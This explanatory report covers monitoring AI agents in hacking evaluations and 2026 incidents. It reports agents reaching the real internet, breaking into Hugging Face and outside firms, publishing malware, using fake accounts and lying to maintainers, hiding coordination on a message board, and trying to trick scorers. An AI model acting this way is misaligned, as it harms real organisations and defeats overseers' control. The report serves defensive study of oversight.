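# Alert fatigue and missed detections when monitoring AI agents that are told to attack

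## What a monitor faces when an agent is told to attack

AI developers and government institutes test how well a model can break into computers by telling it to attack a practice target. They give the model tools and a goal, and record how far it gets. During the test, the model scans networks, guesses passwords, steals login details and writes exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). A monitor is software or a person that examines this activity and raises alerts. It cannot treat an attack as a sign of trouble, because the testers asked for attacks. It has to find the rare attack that leaves the practice target and reaches a real person or company. Several did so in 2026, and some went unnoticed for months.

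Hospitals and corporate security teams have long dealt with alerts that mostly need no action. Staff there can become slower or less careful in responding, which is called alert fatigue. The published accounts of what went wrong in the AI tests mostly point to missing monitors, misread signals and weak escalation rather than alert fatigue.

### Agents, sandboxes and practice targets

An AI agent is a language model that can act by using tools. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute, current agents can browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents. An agent works in a loop. The model writes out some reasoning (its chain of thought), issues a command, receives the result from the computer, and reasons again. A run is one attempt at one task from start to finish, and a transcript is the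 record of the run's instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Transcripts can be very long. In the break-ins that Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, examined in its alignment assessment, each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one transcript contained more than 2,000 actions.

The commands run inside a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that limit what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. Most sandboxes have some opening. OpenAI's agents needed to install software, so the company let them reach an internal server that supplied packages, and they used that server to get onto the internet.

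Inside the sandbox, the agent often faces a capture-the-flag task, a format that human hackers use for practice and competition. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, testers give the model a fictional scenario and hide a piece of secret information (the flag) on another machine, which the model must break into and retrieve the flag from by any method it finds. A cyber range is a more elaborate target, a simulated network that mimics real systems. The newest public example is Zero Energy, described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its builders imitated a company network, put the design through a security review, and did not plant a way in, so an agent had to find one.

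Builders of simulated networks add realistic detail because success against an obviously fake network would reveal little about a real one. Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking target is therefore not clear evidence to a model that it has left the simulation. It is not clear evidence to a monitor reading the same output either.

Developers tell agents to attack so that they can learn what a model can do before the public has access to it, and design safeguards to match. OpenAI's internal rules, for instance, set a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model crosses it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. To find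 out, testers have to let the model attempt such attacks, because they can't tell from its specifications.

### Why the testers switch the filters off

Models that the public can use normally come with cyber classifiers, filters that block requests or outputs that could help a cyberattack. Testers turn them off for capability tests because a single flagged turn is enough to end a session, so the results would reflect the filters rather than the agent's abilities. Anthropic later ran three versions of its own classifiers over the transcripts of three incidents. Every version triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments) of the instructions, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored the agents' actions alone, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the agent had reached the public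 internet.

OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it also runs its ExploitGym evaluation, a set of 898 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, without its production classifiers, to estimate the most a model can do. AISI, which tests companies' models, also left the open internet accessible in the evaluation behind its *Incident Report* (2026), because a capable human attacker would have it.

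Anthropic has correctly observed that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. This does little to solve the monitoring problem, because the same safeguards would also have blocked the legitimate runs, so they can't pick out the part of the exercise that went wrong.

The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents, for example, still had some protection because they had kept their safety training. But the tests also encourage unsafe behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how cyber evaluations favour persistence and ingenuity in working around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. An agent that tries to break through every barrier does well on these tests, but the same behaviour is a problem when the system belongs to somebody else.

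Developers have moved some way towards disconnecting their tests from the internet, but they still need a monitor because isolation can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026. AISI resumed most of its testing that autumn only after it had tightened internet access, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) also lists real-time monitoring among the changes. The institute was right to want both. In Anthropic's incidents, the testers believed that the internet was off, but a configuration mistake had left it on. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection and made one through an unknown flaw in the package server.

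### One port scan, several meanings

Whether an attack is acceptable depends on the scope, the written list of targets, actions and networks that a test allows. A permitted attack is an offensive action within the scope, against a target that belongs to the test. An out-of-scope action is one the scope does not allow, whether or not it harms anyone. Real-world harm means damage to people or systems outside the test, or unauthorised access to those systems.

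A monitor may be unable to tell from an action alone whether it is permitted. In an invented example, an agent runs a one-line command that scans the first thousand ports of a mail server at Harrow Freight, a fictional company created for the test. (A port is a numbered entry point on a computer, and a scan tries each in turn to see which respond.) The scan is a permitted attack if the scope lists the mail server, but it is out of scope if the scope lists only Harrow Freight's web server, even though the mail server is simulated and the scan hurts nobody.

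Now suppose that someone left the sandbox connected to the internet, and that a real Harrow Freight exists. The agent addresses the server by name, so its scan reaches the real company's server and is again out of scope. If that server is old and crashes under the load, the scan also causes real-world harm. But if the real Harrow Freight has agreed in writing to let agents scan the server as part of the test, the attack is permitted even if the server crashes. The agent types the same line in every version. A shared name is plausible, since Anthropic found that the fictional target in one of its incidents had the same name as a real website.

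A monitor needs to know where the traffic actually goes and what the testers authorised, and the command contains neither. In Anthropic's incidents, none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, so even an attentive monitor would have had no list to check against. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to put the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries into every prompt, and to give the monitor the scope too. It also wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies when the configuration is wrong, whereas an agent that believes a false claim about its access can reason that anything it manages to reach must be part of the simulation.

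Out-of-scope actions and real-world harm also need separate counts. AISI found 19 actions beyond the limits of its test, in 10 of 122 runs. Some were aimed at real people, but AISI reports no evidence that real-world harm resulted. A monitor that flagged only real-world harm would have had nothing to report, even though there were 19 out-of-scope actions to detect.

### What a monitor can see, and when

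In the scan example, an alert is correct if the scan hits the stranger's server and somebody acts on the alert. An alert on the scan of a listed server is a false alarm. Raising no alert on that scan is correct silence, which is the right response to nearly everything an agent does in these tests. A miss is a harmful or out-of-scope action that raises no alert, or whose alert leads to no action. This definition treats the people who receive alerts as part of the detection system, so an action is still a miss if the software raises an alert at the right moment but the person on call closes the ticket without acting.

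Making a given monitor more sensitive catches more harm but also interrupts more legitimate work. This tradeoff is hard because harm is rare. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which the agent had broken into real systems. A seventh turned up later among transcripts that the first search had left out.

A live monitor can block an action or end the run while the agent is still working. The one that Anthropic built after its incidents looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it, and unexpected internet access. When it flags something, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a human. Each false alarm therefore throws away a run that may be many hours old. False alarms could also bias the results if the most inventive agents are the ones that trigger them.

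An offline monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted. It can use the whole record, including the outcome, and it doesn't disrupt runs, but it cannot prevent anything. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts from the rest, so runs outside the sample were not monitored. At AISI, general security monitoring raised the alert on 28 July, which led investigators to find behaviour dating back to 25 July.

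Monitors of either kind have three sorts of evidence: network traffic, the agent's actions and its chain of thought. Network traffic shows where data went and how much. AISI was alerted by traffic leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic. An agent cannot easily dispute this evidence, but traffic does not reveal the agent's purpose, and a test that allows internet access produces plenty of innocent traffic. The agent's actions, meaning its commands and their results, show what it tried, but they can be as ambiguous as the port scan. In its chain of thought, the agent may state its purpose plainly, for instance by writing that its target looks like a real company.

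*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are now commonly used as monitors to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, alongside ordinary network monitoring. The chain of thought is the most informative of these sources and probably the least dependable, because models do not always write out everything that affects their behaviour, and what they write can be wrong. Taylor and colleagues also found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

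### Four ways to miss an attack

Alert fatigue, in the strict sense, means responding more slowly or less carefully after seeing many alerts that needed no action. It is one of several causes of missed detections, and these causes can be hard to tell apart from outside because the result is the same: harm occurred and nobody stopped it.

Sometimes no monitor is running. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it acknowledges that they did not run on the evaluations from which its agents broke out. In other cases a monitor is present but raises no alert. When Anthropic replayed one of its incidents through an offline monitor, only about 1% of the agent's actions were flagged, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. And sometimes people receive an alert, investigate it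 and misjudge it. On 27 June 2026 a security tool at OpenAI reported a port sweep inside the research environment. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A port sweep might look unremarkable in a hacking test.

None of this is evidence of fatigue. To show fatigue, an investigator would need to compare how the same responders handled similar alerts when there were few and when there were many, and check whether they became slower or more careless. A single bad decision isn't enough, because a rested person with poor information may make the same one. The closest published case concerns training environments, not attack tests. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags on flawed environments as false positives, in a year when new environments were arriving faster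 than its systems could vet them. Fatigue could explain those dismissals, but loose criteria for dismissing a flag could explain them equally well. Anthropic is tightening the criteria and does not mention fatigue.

The cause of a missed detection matters because the remedies conflict. If no monitor was running, the developer needs wider coverage, which produces more alerts. If a monitor ran but raised no alert, it needs better evidence or a lower threshold, and a lower threshold also produces more alerts. If a reviewer misjudged an alert, the remedy is better information and clearer rules about when to stop a run. Only fatigue calls for fewer alerts, and a developer who wrongly blames fatigue might cut alerts from a system that was already detecting too little.

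Alert fatigue may not have caused the failures of 2026, but the fixes could cause it. OpenAI now expects the people it pages about the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Each such alert takes up to half an hour of someone's close attention or interrupts an experiment, and a developer can sustain only so much of either. A monitor therefore has to distinguish permitted attacks from real harm without producing more alerts than people can judge. It could avoid missing harmful attacks by flagging every attack, or avoid tiring people by flagging nothing, but doing both at once is harder.

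## What was detected and missed in the 2026 incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that agents in their hacking tests had attacked real people or companies. AISI noticed after three days. OpenAI took almost eight weeks from the first sighting of disallowed internet access, and Anthropic's oldest incident went undiscovered for about seven months. None of them learned of the attacks from a monitor built to watch the tests. General security tools raised the decisive alerts at OpenAI and AISI, and Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its case.

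People at OpenAI saw warning signs on three occasions before the agents broke into another company.

### OpenAI: three warnings in six weeks

The trouble began in May, outside the hacking tests, when OpenAI gave some agents training tasks that depended on files they could not reach. On 12 May one of them left a note on the internal package server, asking any agent that had the missing file to upload it. Many agents shared one login for that server, so others could read the note and answer it without breaking into anything. Agents began finding such notes the next day, and gradually came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May agents were also using a flaw in the server to reach the public internet.

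At around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has not explained how the team interpreted this or whom it told, but agents kept using both the board and the route to the internet. The activity should have been easier to interpret than an alert from a hacking test, because one of the training tasks that OpenAI describes from that month was filling in a spreadsheet, which does not involve attacking anything.

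The second warning came a month later. On the evening of 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the package server. Within about a day, the port sweep of 27 June set off an alert. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised letting the run continue.

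That advice has some merit, since nothing suggests that the responders knew of any harm outside the company. But the package server was part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, not a target in the test, and moving through the network from there was out of scope on any reasonable reading of the rules. The responders had established that the sweep came from an authorised test, and they seem to have accepted this as a reason to let it continue, although it did not show that the test's rules allowed the sweep.

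They also appear to have missed the more serious problem, which was the agents' administrator access. OpenAI does not mention this access among the findings of 27 June, and the agents kept using it for another week to run their own commands on the server.

The agents' traffic eventually overwhelmed the server, which went down late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and scripts that let the agents execute commands. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. By the early hours of 6 July they had a rebuilt server running, without the shared login and with the vulnerable paths blocked. They also reported the flaw to the server's developer. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

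The server repair was quick and competent, but the agents still tended to look for a way out. Less than 12 hours after the rebuilt server came online, the first of three attempts to reach outside addresses through it had failed. Another attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July (all times are in Coordinated Universal Time). *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on containing AI systems, points out that the rebuild had also erased the message board. By that afternoon agents had made a new one, writing their messages into folder names instead of leaving files.

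OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board at the time, or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Yet the internal team had found the board in May, and the responders of 27 June had found it too. That information hadn't reached the leaders who needed it, and another alert on the same activity might not have reached them either. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

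### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents in several evaluation runs inferred that it might hold the solutions to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. On Saturday 11 July agents ran their first commands on one of the company's production machines. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In total they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

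OpenAI's chronology lists no internal alert between 8 July and 18 July. OpenAI had no reasoning monitors on these evaluations, so detection depended on its security tools, which evidently missed the outgoing attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, though not immediately. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data, and that a connection between several such signals exposed the intrusion. However, *Deviant Machines* quotes the company's later finding that its systems had combined the first signals into a coherent picture of an attack but "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the oncall team".

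The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* puts their whole stay at roughly two and a half days. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, the last of them on the Monday afternoon. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so staff probably learned of it on the Monday or soon afterwards, when the agents had been inside for about two days. The company later changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend timing made things worse, although Hugging Face doesn't say so.

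The investigators then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Testers have a similar problem with cyber classifiers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

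Even then, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and neither did OpenAI. On 17 July, after learning of the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The connection emerged indirectly. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with the package server. The requests came from a new attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They had also taken over an underlying machine and created a new administrator account, and at 17:34 one agent solved the challenge it had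 been working on.

OpenAI gives the times but not the discussions, so the delay could reflect slow investigation, a slow decision or difficulty finding the right runs to stop. Whatever the cause, the delay was serious, because an attacker that can get from one machine to several groups of machines in 13 hours can do a great deal in five and a half hours.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating different parts of the same attack. OpenAI learned of the harm nine days after it began, and did so partly because its agents had gone on to attack OpenAI too. Without that second attack, Hugging Face might still have made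 the connection from the server's name, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal models behind most of the attack, but it found one more version running at low volume and shut that down on 29 July.

### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, access for an independent review of the agents' behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk published the results in August.

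The incident was larger than the first announcement suggested. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that draws on the investigations by OpenAI and METR, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents were discussing their work on a server that OpenAI itself operated, so a monitor would have had more to detect than one stealthy agent in a single run.

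The agents' motives are less clear. OpenAI's first report described agents trying to find the answers and cheat, and Hugging Face's forensic work supports that reading. According to *Deviant Machines*, METR found that agents most often joined in because they were curious about the scoring program and hoped to trick it. OpenAI later reported that most of the agents already had the correct flag. Their reasoning showed that they wrongly believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method.

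This last finding seems to conflict with another from OpenAI's technical report. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Both findings could be true if agents had obtained flags by an unintended route and then looked for a solution that would seem legitimate. If so, a monitor that reduced scrutiny once an agent had its flag would have done so too early.

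Breaking into Hugging Face was out of scope whether an agent wanted the answer, wanted to fool the scorer or was merely curious, so a monitor could judge it without settling the dispute over motive. The concentration on unsolved tasks would have been more useful to OpenAI's reviewers at the time, because there were too few of them to read everything and they could have started with those tasks.

Some agents declined to take part. *Deviant Machines* quotes a clear warning from one of them, which said the board showed others gaining control of Hugging Face machines and called this "clearly unethical". OpenAI has since estimated that its newer reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

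### Anthropic: incidents found by looking back

Anthropic started its review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It quickly found transcripts suggesting internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among the 141,006 runs. On Monday 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests.

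The search was fast once it began, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything, according to the company, so it could not rely on victims to raise the alarm.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular read the evaluation logs during the runs. Anthropic's list of omitted steps also includes checking every possible path to the internet before the tests and having both companies review transcripts and network records more thoroughly. Any of these steps might have worked, because the agents left plenty of evidence.

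Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the real company whose name matched the fictional target's. The agent had trouble reaching the simulated system, found the real one online and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the agent eventually wrote in its reasoning, which nobody was reading, that the system was real. In two of them it then argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. This recognition did not make the agent stop in any of the four runs.

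In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI required an email address, and the first email provider the agent tried required a phone number. The agent tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number before it found a free email provider with fewer requirements. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay" if this were the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

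Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, which was a successful detection in a narrow sense and much faster than any by Anthropic. But Anthropic's account contains no sign that the removal led anyone back to the test. An outside defender can stop the part of an attack it sees without knowing that an AI developer is responsible, and the run can continue.

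The third incident involved an internal research model. Unable to reach its assigned target, it scanned about 9,000 others online and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it noticed that the application sat in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the company was real and ended the attack. The agent itself was the only safeguard that worked. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, and Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

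In one respect, these three incidents were easy cases for a monitor. The tests were supposed to be offline, so any successful connection to the public internet was evidence of a fault. A check on outgoing traffic could have triggered an alert without any judgement about the agent's intentions, and 9,000 scans would have provided many opportunities to detect the problem.

The fourth incident shows that a review after the fact can have blind spots of its own. It took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first review missed it because the company had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, both because there were so many and because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while they were assembling material for METR, which had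 agreed to conduct an independent investigation. (A much wider search afterwards found no further cases as severe.)

Anthropic has published little detail about the January run, but it says the model broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. An agent's attempt to quit seems like a useful warning that is easy to monitor, but in this test it apparently neither ended the run nor brought in a person.

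Reviewers who had the transcripts could still misinterpret them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it believed that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Anthropic's staff had days to consider the question, but a responder reading the same reasoning during a run would have minutes.

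### AISI: an alert about a side effect

AISI's case was harder because it had deliberately left internet access enabled. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions. The other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary of AISI's technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI does not regard this as a full explanation, because agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still went out of scope.

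The most serious sequence came from Mythos 5. It searched the code-sharing platform GitHub for words connected with its fictional scenario, found a project that it took to be part of the task, and proposed a change to it that contained malicious code. The agent then opened a second account to vouch for the code and sent the project's maintainers emails from invented people. AISI's diagram of the run, which software developer Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, covers 34.5 hours.

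Strangers noticed the attack before AISI did. One suspicious user opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to, and someone warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware. The agent denied this and used its second account to post a favourable review. It had planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the review would look independent. A human maintainer refused the code.

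The people who recognised the attack had no obvious way of knowing that AISI, a government institute, was running the account. AISI's own security tool raised an alert on the morning of 28 July because the agent was using Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub. The malicious code, false identities and emails had not set off any alert at AISI. If the agent had been able to use GitHub without Tor, the institute might have found out considerably later.

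AISI's response was the best of the three. Staff running the evaluation began to read the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. AISI declared an incident, ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. On 19 July, OpenAI had taken more than five times as long just to begin stopping runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because AISI had only one evaluation to shut down and an alert that led directly to the machine, while OpenAI's responders were dealing with odd requests from shared infrastructure. It also helped that the people who looked at AISI's alert knew the test and could tell that a proposal to a stranger's project was not part of it.

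AISI then went back through all 122 runs. *AI Security Incident Case*, an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS, says the review covered more than 212,000 messages, or about one out-of-scope action per 11,000 messages. AISI has also scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

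Clearer information might not have led the agent to stop by itself. AISI researchers tested this in November by resuming the run from just before the attack, with simulated tools so that nothing could reach the real internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people. The researchers made the wording neutral, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real.

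With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. With only about four, it would usually acknowledge, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and harmful. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the number of continued attacks to 3 in 25. A simulated rerun can't reproduce the original conditions exactly, and the researchers point out that scope instructions would normally appear in the prompt. Still, the agent could describe the harm correctly and cause it anyway, so its own judgment is a poor substitute for a monitor that can end the run.

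The summaries also matter to human reviewers, because a person short of time would naturally read a summary before hundreds of pages of transcript. This summary described the victims as part of the simulation.

### Sorting the misses by cause

Besides the incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues cite an August disclosure by Meta about an outside cyber evaluation of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and a September report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had bypassed site limits during internal tests, as Southern reported. The cases from OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI are documented in enough detail to sort by cause.

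Two of the incidents do not fit clearly into one category. Hugging Face's software detected the attack but rated its severity too low to page anyone. No person had an alert to misjudge, so this case belongs with the monitors that raised no alert. AISI's general security monitoring eventually raised an alert, but AISI had no monitor that examined what the agents were doing during the test, so the three days before the alert count as a missing monitor.

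| Incident | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, around 26 May | A team saw the message board and disallowed internet access, and both continued | Warning misjudged or not passed on |
| OpenAI, 27 June | Responders traced a port sweep to ExploitGym, and on-call staff let the run continue | Alert misjudged |
| OpenAI, 5–7 July | Responders repaired the server, and hacking tests resumed within two days | Alert misjudged: they fixed the flaw but did not recognise the wider behaviour |
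| OpenAI, 8–18 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | No monitor on the agents' reasoning |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Software recognised an attack but did not page the on-call team | No alert reached a person |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April onwards | Agents broke into three organisations, and nobody noticed until late July | No live monitor |
| Anthropic, January | An agent broke into outside systems, and the July review overlooked the transcripts | No live monitor, then an incomplete search |
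| AISI, 25–28 July | Agents targeted real people for up to three days | No monitor built for the test |

The last column omits fatigue because no source gives it as a cause. OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's July account, AISI's incident report and Hugging Face's disclosure also do not list the number of alerts as a cause. Hugging Face does mention the daily noise in its security data, but the failure it admits to is a wrong severity rating. Anthropic gives volume as a reason its search was incomplete, but it means the volume of transcripts to be searched, not of alerts waiting for a response.

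If alert fatigue played a part, it was most likely in the decision of 27 June, when a person looked at a correct alert and let the activity continue. OpenAI's technical report includes no figures for the alerts its on-call staff had handled in the preceding weeks, so readers outside the company cannot check.

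## Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

If Anthropic had run a good monitor on each of its hacking tests before the summer of 2026, nearly all of the alerts would still have been false alarms, because the agents so rarely broke into real systems. In AISI's test, agents went out of scope much more often, so most alerts from the same monitor would have been correct.

### From test scores to precision

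Developers can test a monitor on old runs that people have already checked. This gives them its detection rate, the share of harmful runs that set off an alert, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that do. (A run is harmful if the agent did something the monitor should flag.) But someone who receives an alert needs to know the precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Precision depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful.

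Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, connects these quantities, and a simple count is enough to derive it. Take N runs with a base rate of p, so that pN runs are harmful and (1 − p)N are harmless. If the detection rate is d, the monitor raises d × pN correct alerts. If the false-alarm rate is f, it also raises f × (1 − p)N false alarms. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

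$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When harm is rare, even a monitor that catches every harmful run raises few correct alerts. Nearly all the other runs it checks are harmless, and each of those could trigger a false alarm.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates Bayes' theorem with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive, along with 9,999 healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People often guess a far higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

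Axelsson then applied the theorem to intrusion detection systems, which watch computer networks for break-ins. The hypothetical network had a few tens of workstations and generated a million log records a day. Axelsson grouped these into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumed two intrusions a day, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. If the system detected every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. But if detection stayed perfect and the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, because there would be about 100 false alarms a day and two real intrusions.

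Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends more on how rarely it flags harmless activity than on how well it recognises attacks. Among the detectors with published results at the time, a few came close to the required false-alarm rate, and several had rates ten to a thousand times higher than required.

The problem had hardly eased two decades later. Even a false-alarm rate well under 1% can produce more alarms than analysts can check when there is enough harmless activity. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, applied a typical false-alarm rate for detectors that look for unusual traffic, 0.37% of data packets, to an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. The organisation would get about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst could check 12 an hour, it would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Nobody would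 run a detector that way, and Erbacher uses the figures only to show the order of magnitude.

### Six break-ins among 141,006 runs

Hacking tests for AI agents involve far fewer items than network traffic, but harm can be about as rare as in Axelsson's network. Anthropic first found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. On those runs, a hypothetical monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged, on average, 5.4 of the six harmful runs and 1,410 of the 141,000 harmless ones. Its precision would have been 5.4 divided by 1,415.4, or about 0.4%, which means roughly one alert in 260 would have been correct.

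If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to judge each alert, which is a guess, these alerts would take one person about 470 hours, or nearly three months of full-time work. At the pace Erbacher assumes for network analysts, they would take under 120 hours, but a reviewer who has to read a transcript with thousands of actions could easily need more than 20 minutes per alert.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma this creates for network security. Acting on every alert is expensive when most are false, but ignoring the alerts makes the detector useless. For Anthropic's runs, acting on every alert still looks worthwhile in theory. Reviewers would spend about 87 hours for each break-in they found, and a company whose customer data an agent had copied would probably think that worth the time. A live monitor that ended a run at every alert would stop only one harmless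 run in a hundred. But this calculation assumes that reviewers examine the thousandth alert as carefully as the first.

For half of the alerts to be correct, the monitor could raise only about five false alarms in 141,000 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of about 0.004%. The reviewer would then have 11 alerts to read and could finish in an afternoon. Better detection alone can't achieve this, because even with a detection rate of 100%, precision stays at 0.4% if the false-alarm rate is still 1%.

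It would also be hard to confirm that a monitor was this good. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a developer would have to test it on about 78,000 harmless runs with no false alarms to be 95% confident that its false alarm rate was low enough.

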